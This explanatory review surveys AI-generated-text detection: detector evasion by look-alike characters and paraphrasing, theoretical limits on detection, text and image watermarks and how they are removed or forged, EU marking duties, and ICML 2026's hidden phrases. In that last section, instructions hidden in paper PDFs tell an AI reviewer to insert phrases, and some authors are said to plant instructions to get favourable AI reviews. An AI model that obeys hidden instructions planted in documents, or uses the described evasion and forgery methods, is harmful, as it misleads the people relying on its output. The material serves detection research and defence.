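Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that replacing Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets got 41% of AI texts past a detector based on RoBERTa. NFKC normalisation, a standard clean-up, made no difference because it doesn't convert letters from one alphabet to another. A lookup table that replaced each look-alike with its Latin counterpart cut evasion to 2%. The detector was still poor, since at its usual threshold it also flagged 76.3% of human research abstracts.

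A better detector gives a similar result. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, compared cleaning the training texts with cleaning the texts to be scored. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Training texts | Texts to be scored | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | As submitted | 11% | 1% |
| Not cleaned | As submitted | 86% | 74% |
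| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 97% | 97% |

Cleaning the training set made many altered texts identical to others, and the program discarded the duplicates, so the detector never learned to handle the characters used in the alterations. Cleaning the submitted text restored recall to its level on unaltered text.

Cleaning also protects human writers. In the tests by Shill and Nandi, average log-likelihood flagged 98.5% of human texts with invisible characters before cleaning and 1.0% after. A longer lookup table did more harm than a short one because it also changed ordinary characters in unaltered texts and increased false positives for four of the nine detectors.

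Replacing some words with synonyms, which a lookup table can't reverse, cut Binoculars' recall from 74% to 30% but had much less effect on the two trained detectors, RADAR and RoBERTa.

### Training on rewritten text

Detector companies can buy rewriting tools and train on their output. Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram's maker, ran both human and AI texts through the tools that preserved the quality of the text. They labelled each result by its origin, so that the detector would learn to ignore the rewriting instead of treating it as a sign of AI. Rewritten texts made up under 1% of the training data, but the team repeated each one 18 times.

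They tested the detector on student essays and on AI essays with the same topics. The first two columns use a threshold for each detector that flags 5% of human essays, and the last two use its normal threshold:

| Detector | AI essays caught | Rewritten AI essays caught | Rewritten AI essays caught, normal threshold | Human essays flagged, normal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
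| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Masrour's detector, without rewritten training texts | 100% | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Masrour's detector, with them | 100% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

At the normal threshold, training on rewritten text seems to raise recall from 73% to 97.5%, but it also raises wrong flags from about 3 to 34 per 1,000 human essays. When the detectors with and without this training are both set to a 5% false-positive rate, the gain is only 2.6 points, so lowering the threshold would have given much of the improvement without new training. When Masrour and colleagues also trained on the output of the worse rewriting tools, false positives rose to 6%.

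These are a vendor's own results, and a 5% false-positive rate is far too high to base accusations on. But the independent test by Jabarian and Imas is consistent with the vendor's results, since Pangram missed far fewer rewritten passages than GPTZero.

Training detectors on more rewritten text does not always help. Mady and colleagues added paraphrases to their training data and got no improvement. Their detectors caught between 76% and 90% of paraphrased AI text. In a separate experiment, using about six times as much data from RAID, which includes many altered texts, raised recall on RAID by half a point but lowered it on another collection by 3.4 points.

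### What each side can do

Someone with access to a detector can rewrite a text until it passes and submit only that version. Masrour and colleagues tuned a rewriter on examples that had got past their detector, but the detector still caught 93.2% of the rewriter's output at the normal threshold. If each new version had an independent 6.8% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is about 51% (1 − 0.932¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once is likely to fail again, but a single-attempt detection rate still overstates how well a public detector resists repeated rewriting.

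A company can limit how many checks people can run, restrict checks to verified users or look for repeated submissions of similar texts, as Krishna and colleagues suggest for their database. These limits also make it harder for outside researchers to measure the detector's errors, and they don't work for a detector that anyone can download. Some evaders don't need to rewrite the text, because a model that imitates a particular author can get past commercial detectors on the first attempt, as some did in Epoch AI's test.

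Detector companies have an advantage over evaders because they can keep improving their detectors after an essay is submitted or an article is published. An evader can test a text against today's detector but not against next year's, which may have been trained on the same rewriting tool's output. A university that keeps old essays can score them again with the newer detector.

Late detection is of limited use if the student has graduated or the website has already earned its ad revenue. Rescoring old texts with an updated detector also creates new false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, rechecking 100,000 human essays would wrongly flag about 100, and the next version of the detector might flag a different 100. By then, the students may no longer have the drafts and notes that could clear them.

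## The argument that detection must become impossible

The earlier sections covered failures of particular detectors, which better ones might avoid. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that all possible detectors face a limit that gets stricter as language models improve. Their argument, which a journal published in 2025, has three steps:

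1. A detector can separate human text from AI text only as far as their probability distributions differ.
2. More advanced models produce text whose distribution is closer to that of human text.
3. Even the best possible detector therefore gets worse as models advance, until it can only guess.

Step 1 is a correct theorem about every detector, but step 2 is a forecast about generators and could be wrong. Testers have to measure separately how well current detectors work. A detector can miss text that a better one would catch, and it can work well for as long as generated text remains very different from human writing.

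### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose there were only four ways to end an email, and people and a model used them with these probabilities:

| Sign-off | People (P) | Model (Q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best wishes | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Thanks | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cheers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Yours | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

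TV is half the sum of the differences, which is 0.1 here:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of texts. In this example, the set with the largest gap contains only "Best wishes", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

### The limit on every detector

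A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of possible texts, A. Its recall is Q(A), the chance that an AI text falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is P(A). No set has a larger gap between the two than TV, so

recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

A detector that flags "Best wishes" has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 40%. No other rule for the four sign-offs has a gap of more than 10 points between the two rates.

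The limit on AUC follows from the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate in a square with sides of length 1. The curve has to stay on or below a line that starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees and reaches the top of the square when the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. The area above this line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. The area below it is therefore

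AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

For several values of TV, the limits are:

| TV | Highest AUC | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 95% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of human and AI texts. It uses the version of the limit in *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), under which every detector misclassifies at least ½(1 − TV) of the texts. A university could get 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate only if TV were at least 0.89.

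The best detector does not always reach the AUC limit. For the four sign-offs, its AUC is 0.57, while the limit is 0.595. It reaches the limit only for special distributions, such as those where the model sometimes writes things that no person would and never writes some things that people do.

Critics objected that models choose words with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. With a 64-bit seed, a model can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different texts from one prompt, a tiny fraction of what a person might write. TV is then close to 1, and the theorem sets almost no limit on detection. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector without the seed could not use this difference in any feasible amount of computing time, and they prove that the original limit still holds for such a detector, apart from a negligible correction.

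### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but point out that TV grows with the amount of text. Suppose that 50% of people's sentences contain a comma, compared with 60% of a model's, and that the two do not differ in any other way. TV for a single sentence is 0.1. If the sentences are independent, the best detector counts the ones with commas, with approximately these results:

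| Sentences | TV | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 530 | 0.98 | over 0.999 | 99% |

In general, if TV for one sample is δ, the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues gives this as enough samples to reach a chosen AUC:

n = (1/δ²) × ln[2/(1 − AUC)]

For an AUC of 0.99, n is about 530 (100 × ln 200) when δ = 0.1 and about 53,000 when δ = 0.01. The proof wrongly assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUC limit, but 530 is still enough, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, shows that 461 is. Some differences can be detected with far less text. If 10% of a model's sentences were of a kind that no person writes, 38 sentences would be enough for an AUC of 0.99.

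At 20 words per sentence, 530 sentences are about 10,600 words, much longer than most student essays. The reply works better for a social media account with thousands of posts, if the same source wrote them all. A student who used a model for one essay out of five would not meet that condition.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether real detectors improve with more text. Giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something else probably helped, such as retraining the classifier on pairs.

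### When sentences depend on each other

Sadasivan and colleagues object that the sentences of an essay are not independent. In an extreme case, a writer who used a comma in the first sentence would use one in every sentence. The later sentences would then add no information, and TV would stay at 0.1 however long the essay was.

Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers sentences that depend on one another. It divides a text into independent groups, such as paragraphs on different topics, and uses a number ρ from 0 to 1 for how strongly each sentence depends on the earlier ones in its group. The proof works only if ρ(c − 1)/c is less than δ/2, where c is the number of sentences in a group. With δ = 0.1 and five-sentence paragraphs, ρ has to be below about 0.06. The theorem guarantees nothing for more strongly connected prose, although detection may still be possible.

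In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) give a stronger answer to the narrower question of whether one known model wrote a text. They measure the text's log-perplexity under that model, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token. In a long text, this average settles near the model's entropy if the model wrote it, and near a different value if a distinguishable source did. They prove that the false positive and false negative rates both fall exponentially with the text's length, even though each token may depend on all the earlier ones.

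Dependence between words therefore does not by itself make detection impossible. But the proof assumes that the other source is distinguishable from the model, so it does not apply to a model that writes exactly like a person.

The theorem by Wu and colleagues fits the same framework. If a share α of a model's sentences could equally have come from a person, the effective distance per sentence falls from δ to (1 − α)δ, so the detector needs more text.

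### Many human writers

So far, P has stood for human writing as a whole. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives each student a separate distribution, which the university does not know. Suppose a share π of students write within a distance δ of AI text. A detector with recall r must wrongly flag each of them with a probability of at least r − δ, so its average false-positive rate is at least

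π × (r − δ).

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI text, so a detector with 80% recall would wrongly flag at least 7.5% of all human essays. If the university instead required a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, recall could be no higher than 6%. These limits would hold even if language models stopped improving, because they come from the variety of human writers.

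Garland chose these values as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. He considers an overlap of 5% to 20% plausible at diverse universities, partly because Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged 61% of 91 human-written TOEFL essays as AI-generated. But a weak detector can flag essays that a better one would classify as human, and Pangram later flagged none of the same essays.

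The formula can also give an upper limit on the overlap. Pangram's makers reported a false-positive rate of under 0.1% on school essays by learners of English. If the detector's recall on AI essays of the same kind is at least 90%, at most about 0.12% of those learners write within 0.05 of AI text. Garland's theorem is sound, but this evidence suggests its effect is much smaller than in the example, at least for text a model writes from a plain prompt.

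### Edited text

More text makes detection possible again only if AI and human text still differ, and editing can remove the difference. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) calculate how much editing this takes in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*. In their model, each AI token is replaced with probability ε, and the editor can choose the distribution of replacements.

In the sign-off example, the model overuses "Best wishes" by a factor of 1.25, more than any other sign-off. The boundary is then

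ε = 1 − 1/1.25 = 20%.

An editor could replace a random 20% of the model's sign-offs, using "Thanks" for 30% of the replacements, "Cheers" for 40% and "Yours" for 30%. The sign-offs would then have exactly the human distribution, so no detector could distinguish them from human ones, however many emails it examined. If the editor replaced less than 20%, a suitable detector's error rate would approach zero as the number of emails grew.

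For longer texts, the factor is the largest found for any token in any context. The editor needs to match only one human writer, so Li and colleagues use the writer for whom this largest factor is smallest. If the model made some token twice as likely as that writer did, and no token more than twice as likely, the boundary would be 50%. The proof assumes that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens. The ideal detector needs to know the range of human writers and the amount of editing.

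The ideal detector limits how much any single token can count as evidence of a human writer, so a few edited words cannot outweigh the rest of the text. Li and colleagues added such a limit to existing detectors and tested them on AI text with 20% of it replaced by human passages. When the replacements were at random positions, the limit raised the recall of one detector, Binoculars, by 27 percentage points at a 5% false-positive rate.

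### Whether better generators write more like people

Sadasivan and colleagues ran two experiments to support step 2. In one, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-token texts, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger networks came closer to the training distribution. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the web pages it was trained on. There are too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities directly, so they sorted the tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger. But grouping tokens can hide differences between texts, so the true TV may be much larger and might not fall with model size.

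*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives theoretical support for this argument. If a program can tell a model's output from its training text, a researcher can use that program to adjust the model's probabilities and improve its predictions. So if making a model larger barely improves its predictions, such a program can find little difference between its output and the training text. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than today's language models, and programs of limited size that examine a limited number of tokens. A larger detector, or one that examines a longer passage, could still find a difference.

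Small errors in prediction can also add up to a large TV. *Uncertainty in Authorship* uses an inequality that limits TV to √(KL/2). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts human text, on average, than a perfect model of human writing would, and it adds up over the tokens. For the inequality to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 for a 500-token text, KL would have to average no more than 0.00004 per token. At 0.01 per token, the inequality gives a limit of 1.6, which is uninformative because TV is never above 1.

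These results concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Companies then train the model to follow instructions and give answers people like. This further training does not reward the model for resembling human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares base models, which have only been pretrained, with instruction-tuned ones. The base version of LLaMA 3.1 matched the range of human styles best, and the oldest base model, davinci-002, also did very well.

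*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a study in which instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people. GPT-4o and its smaller version used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often. Llama's base models wrote more like people. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that better instruction-following may have made models' vocabulary and style somewhat less varied. A more capable model can therefore write less like a person than an older one does.

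However, AI text has no single style for a detector to learn. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that model writing differs from human writing in ways that vary by genre. A new model can also differ enough from earlier ones that detectors miss its text for a while. Pangram acknowledged that its detector had classified some text from new OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released version 3.3 to reduce these misses.

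TV is at least a detector's recall minus its false-positive rate, so measured results set a lower limit on it. In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, a later release of that version caught all the plainly prompted text and flagged no human passages. Allowing for sampling error, TV for those 500-word passages was at least about 0.98, or 0.96 if each author's five passages count as one. With plain prompts, models in 2026 were still far from the convergence that step 2 predicts.

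### Imitating one author

The theorem holds for any two distributions, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that P could be one person's writing and Q the output of a model trained to imitate it. Putting a few sample passages in a prompt does not bring P and Q close enough to prevent detection, since the detectors in Epoch AI's test missed only 10% to 18% of imitations made this way.

Further training on an author's books has a much larger effect. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had models write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of well-known authors. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts when the models had only instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a separate version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Pangram flagged 3% of the excerpts from these versions, and GPTZero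 flagged none. Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author.

These versions also imitated style well. Readers with graduate training in creative writing compared the AI excerpts with imitations by similarly trained human writers. The researchers estimate that these readers judged the AI excerpt closer to the author's style about 74% of the time.

This is the best candidate for a case where the theorem makes detection impossible, but the detectors' failure does not prove that TV is small. Their recall could also be low because their training data contained little or no text of this kind. A better test would train a new detector on these models' output and the authors' own pages, then measure its accuracy on other pages. High accuracy would prove that the distributions still differ, while low accuracy would be weaker evidence that they are close, since a better detector might succeed.

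The choice of P also matters. Few people write like Han Kang, one of the novelists in the study, so the output of a model trained on her novels could be very far from human writing as a whole. A detector could catch that output by flagging everything in her style, but it would also flag her novels. For such a model, the relevant limit is Garland's, which depends on the distance between the model's output and the nearest human writer's work.

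## Marks planted in advance: watermarks and the ICML 2026 phrases

The limits in the last section depend on how closely AI text resembles human text. A generator's maker can get around them by planting a watermark, which is a hidden statistical signal in the output. Someone with the right key can test for it, even if the text looks just like human writing to everyone else.

If a watermark's key is random, testers can also calculate the false-positive rate. The null hypothesis is that the writer did not know the key, and the chance that such a writer's text would match it by luck is the same whatever the writer's style. Testers have to estimate an ordinary detector's rate from human works, because it depends on how people write.

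### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, mark text by making a random part of the vocabulary more likely at each position. Before each new token, the program takes four steps:

1. Run the language model to get a raw score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Put the previous token through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number.
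3. Use that number as a seed to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
4. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token, convert the scores to probabilities and draw the next token.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is 7.4 when δ is 2. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But the watermark has little effect where only one word fits. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% after "Barack" and is red, its probability is still at least 99.3% with the watermark.

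The detector needs the hash function and the rule for making the lists, but not the language model. It recreates the list at each position and counts the green tokens. With G green tokens out of T, and a share γ of the vocabulary on each green list, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If half the vocabulary is green, a writer who doesn't know the lists should use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the text has 140, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. The chance of getting that many by luck is less than one in 100 million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens out of 200 and gives a false-positive rate of about 0.003%.

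They tested this on about 500 news-style passages, each 200 tokens long, which the small open model OPT-1.3B generated with δ set to 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. It flagged no human passages, but a sample of that size can only show that the false-positive rate is below about 0.6%. The much lower figure comes from the calculation.

The calculation assumes that each token is an independent random trial. If a human-written article repeats "Barack Obama" 50 times and "Obama" is green after "Barack", one chance match counts 50 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the z-score relies on a bell-curve approximation, which can make false positives more common than calculated.

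### SynthID-Text and its tournaments

Google DeepMind published another method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in 2024. It chooses each token by a knockout tournament:

1. Use the key and the last few tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking 0 or 1 for each round.
2. Draw candidates from the model's own probabilities, for example eight for a three-round tournament. The same token can be drawn more than once.
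3. Pair the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher number for the first round wins, and ties are broken at random.
4. Repeat with the numbers for the later rounds until one candidate is left, and output it.

Suppose there is only one round and two words are equally likely. Half the time the two candidates are different words, and the winner has a 75% chance of having a 1, because it has a 0 only if both candidates do. The other half of the time they are the same word, and the chance is 50%. Marked text has a 1 at 62.5% of such positions, compared with 50% for text written without the key. The detector averages the 0s and 1s over all tokens and rounds. Where one word has nearly all the probability, the candidates are almost always identical and the tournament leaves almost no signal.

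Each word's probability, averaged over all possible keys, is the one the model gave it, which is not generally true of green lists. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google DeepMind served marked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Google's May 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, lists Gemini's text among the content that carries SynthID marks.

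Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text to watermark Claude's text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as supporting it, though some older ones may not mark text reliably under non-default settings. Only approved organisations can use the detector, which tests for Anthropic's key and so cannot recognise Gemini's text.

### Image watermarks and signed records

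SynthID marks images by changing their pixels too slightly for people to notice. Many companies also attach a signed record to the file, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes an image creates a record of how it was made, adds a hash of the image, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the record and image with the matching public key, and the check fails if either has been altered.

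A signed record can hold much more information than a watermark, such as which program made the image and who edited it. But it is stored separately from the pixels in the file, so a screenshot or a change of format can remove it. A watermark is more likely to survive both. OpenAI has used the two together for images since May 2026, as its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains.

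In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID checker to the public, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, it accepts images, video and audio and recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Simons (2026) says in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple's marks is coming, and that users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The public checker does not take text, though the version Google gave early testers in 2025 did.

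Rijo found no published error rates for the checker. Google DeepMind's researchers reported that a version of the image mark for partner companies detected 99.72% of marked images under worst-case alterations, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. These are the developer's own figures. If the public checker had the same false-positive rate, a million checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false detections. Google says people make about a million SynthID checks a day.

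### Short texts, code and rewriting

To be detectable, a text watermark needs a long enough passage and enough freedom in word choice. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes the company's plan to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It found substantially fewer marks in mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word a statement.

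Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector also missed some predictable text, including a list of match times in different time zones and a news passage the model had reproduced almost word for word from memory. Predictability is a problem in code too, and Anthropic expects the mark there to be sparse and to appear mainly where names or wording are arbitrary, such as in comments.

Programmers can also change code without changing what it does. *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024) used a program to make random changes of this kind to watermarked Python code. Even simple changes made the watermark much harder to detect.

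Rewriting prose weakens a green-list mark twice. Replacing a token gives it a random colour, and it also changes the list for the next token. Suppose an editor who doesn't know the key replaces a random quarter of the tokens in one of Kirchenbauer's average passages. The mark survives at a position only if neither the token there nor any token used to make its list has changed:

| Version of the passage | Positions where the mark survives | Green tokens above 100 | z |
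|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 59.5 | 8.4 |
| Edited, each list made from one earlier token | 56% | 33.5 | 4.7 |
| Edited, each list made from four earlier tokens | 24% | 14.1 | 2.0 |

Basing the lists on more of the preceding tokens makes them harder for outsiders to discover but makes the mark easier to remove. OpenAI's detector found only 17% of marked passages after a quarter of the words had changed.

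Longer texts can make up for some of the loss, because paraphrasing by people or models tends to leave some phrases intact. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find a green-list mark after heavy human paraphrasing, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 and purpose-built models, AUC stayed above 0.85 for 200-token passages. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUC of 0.85 would mean a recall of only about 19% at a 1% false-positive rate.

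OpenAI knew of this weakness long before it introduced its mark. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the company had a working watermark detector but considered the watermark "trivial" to bypass by translating the text or rewriting it with another model. OpenAI also worried about the effect on non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

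That worry applies to any text watermark, because a mark shows only that a model chose some of the words. When a person writes an essay and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the mark. Proofreading leaves much less of the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that proofread human text can still trigger detection, while Anthropic says that a few corrections may be too few to register.

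### Removal, forgery and missing marks

An attacker can try to remove an image watermark by adding noise to the picture and having a diffusion model clean it up. The model recomputes the pixels that held the mark but keeps the same scene. Companies can train a watermark to survive particular changes, such as compression, cropping or one kind of regeneration.

However, computer scientists proved in 2023 that "strong" watermarks, which an attacker could not remove without making the work worse, are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered work is still as good as the original, and to make small random changes that, when repeated, can lead to most other good answers to the same prompt.

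The attacker makes a small change to the output, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough rounds, the output is close to a random choice from all the good answers. If the watermark has a low false-positive rate, very few of those answers match the key, so the final version almost certainly doesn't. The attacker doesn't need the key or a generator as good as the original.

The theorem does not rule out watermarks that take a lot of computation to remove, since the attack may need many rounds. Its first assumption is also less likely to hold for long or specialised works, whose quality is hard to judge. The second assumption can fail if a prompt has only a few good answers, but so few answers also leave little room for a watermark.

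Marks can also be forged. Adding "not" to a marked paragraph can reverse its meaning while leaving nearly all of the mark in place. Someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by having a generator that adds SynthID marks make a tiny edit to it, because SynthID's result does not distinguish editing from generation. An attacker who learned the green lists could also write marked text without the model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000, learning every list would require submitting 2.5 billion tokens to a detector if the lists are made from one earlier token, and 125 trillion if they are made from two. Forging a C2PA signature would require the signer's private key.

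Marks are also easy to avoid. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove the step that adds the watermark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026) notes that many makers of image tools have little incentive to mark their output.

A missing mark does not prove that a person made the work. Suppose that 24% of a collection is AI-generated, that half of the AI works come from marked generators, and that the detector finds 80% of the marks. It catches 40% of the AI works, and about 16% of the works with no detected mark are still AI-generated.

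### The duty to mark output in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, 2026). The Act requires this only as far as is technically feasible, and it exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Anyone who uses a generator to make deepfakes of real people, places or events must disclose that they did so (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

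The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) reports that an amending law gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026) reports that the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories to the code.

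The companies apply the rule differently. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, and lets business customers elsewhere turn marking on.

### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid a mark in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that a language model would copy it into any review it wrote. They did this without controlling any generator.

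ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A, described in ICML's *LLM Policy*, banned them except for incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers and web search. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, where a person would not normally see it, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review.

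The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). In one version, the hidden instruction told the model to begin the review with an invented citation, using a random surname and year from 109,989 possible combinations. When the instruction was in white text at the end of the PDF, the citation appeared in 98.6% of the generated reviews. More than 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them.

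The organisers draw the phrases independently of what the reviewer writes, which limits false flags. If each paper has one phrase drawn from a list of W, and a human review happens to contain k phrases from that list, the chance that the paper's phrase is among them is k/W. Writing like a model doesn't increase a reviewer's risk of a false flag unless the review contains more of the listed phrases.

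Rao and colleagues limit the chance of even one false flag across a whole conference (the family-wise error rate). A common method is to divide the permitted chance equally among the reviews. With 10,000 reviews and a limit of 1%, each review would get 0.0001%. But with a list of 1,200 possible openings, the probability of matching by chance is 1 in 1,200, or 0.083%, which is above that limit, so the test could never flag anything.

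Rao and colleagues instead count how often the listed phrases occur in the human reviews. If those reviews contain m matches in total, the chance of any false flag is at most m/W. With W = 1,200 openings and a limit of 1%, m can be up to 12. If there are more matches, the program discards some reviews or phrases before it checks which phrase was assigned to which paper. *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, by Rao, Kumar and colleagues, reports that the test flagged none of the 28,028 human reviews from 2021 or the 10,022 from 2024.

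Using two phrases lowers the risk of a false flag much further. Suppose 40,000 human reviews each contained nine of ICML's 170,000 phrases, and a flag required both of the paper's phrases. The chance of even one false flag would be about 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same figure for the real Policy A reviews. An ordinary detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 40 of 40,000 human reviews.

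The test flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, and deleted their remaining reviews. Of the 506 people, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", whom authors had designated to review in connection with their own submissions. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, which also penalised co-authors who had no part in the reviews.

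The 0.0001 figure accounts only for phrases that appear by coincidence. A reviewer who discovered the hidden instruction might also quote it, for example in a complaint, and the review would then contain both phrases. A person therefore checked every flagged review to make sure it was not just mentioning the watermark. The phrases do not show how much of a review a model wrote, but the organisers did not need to know this because Policy A banned any such use. Together, the phrases and the manual check provide much stronger evidence than a score from an ordinary classifier, such as the one used for the NeurIPS 2026 rejections.

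Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to evade. The hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could delete them or rewrite the model's review. Some models also ignored the instructions, though most followed them more than 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline. The organisers think they may have caught only the most careless violations, so the true number was probably higher than 795.

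Some scientists objected when the organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used the same method later in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that setting traps for reviewers treats them as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. The AI researcher Sara Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not solve the larger problems of peer review.

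Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, replies that it is feasible and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. He says they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort.

Auer also describes a risk that reviewers will wrongly blame authors for the hidden instructions. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which can make the hidden text visible. Some authors have planted instructions in their own papers to get favourable AI reviews, and Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had done this. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never asked could still have marked down an innocent author.

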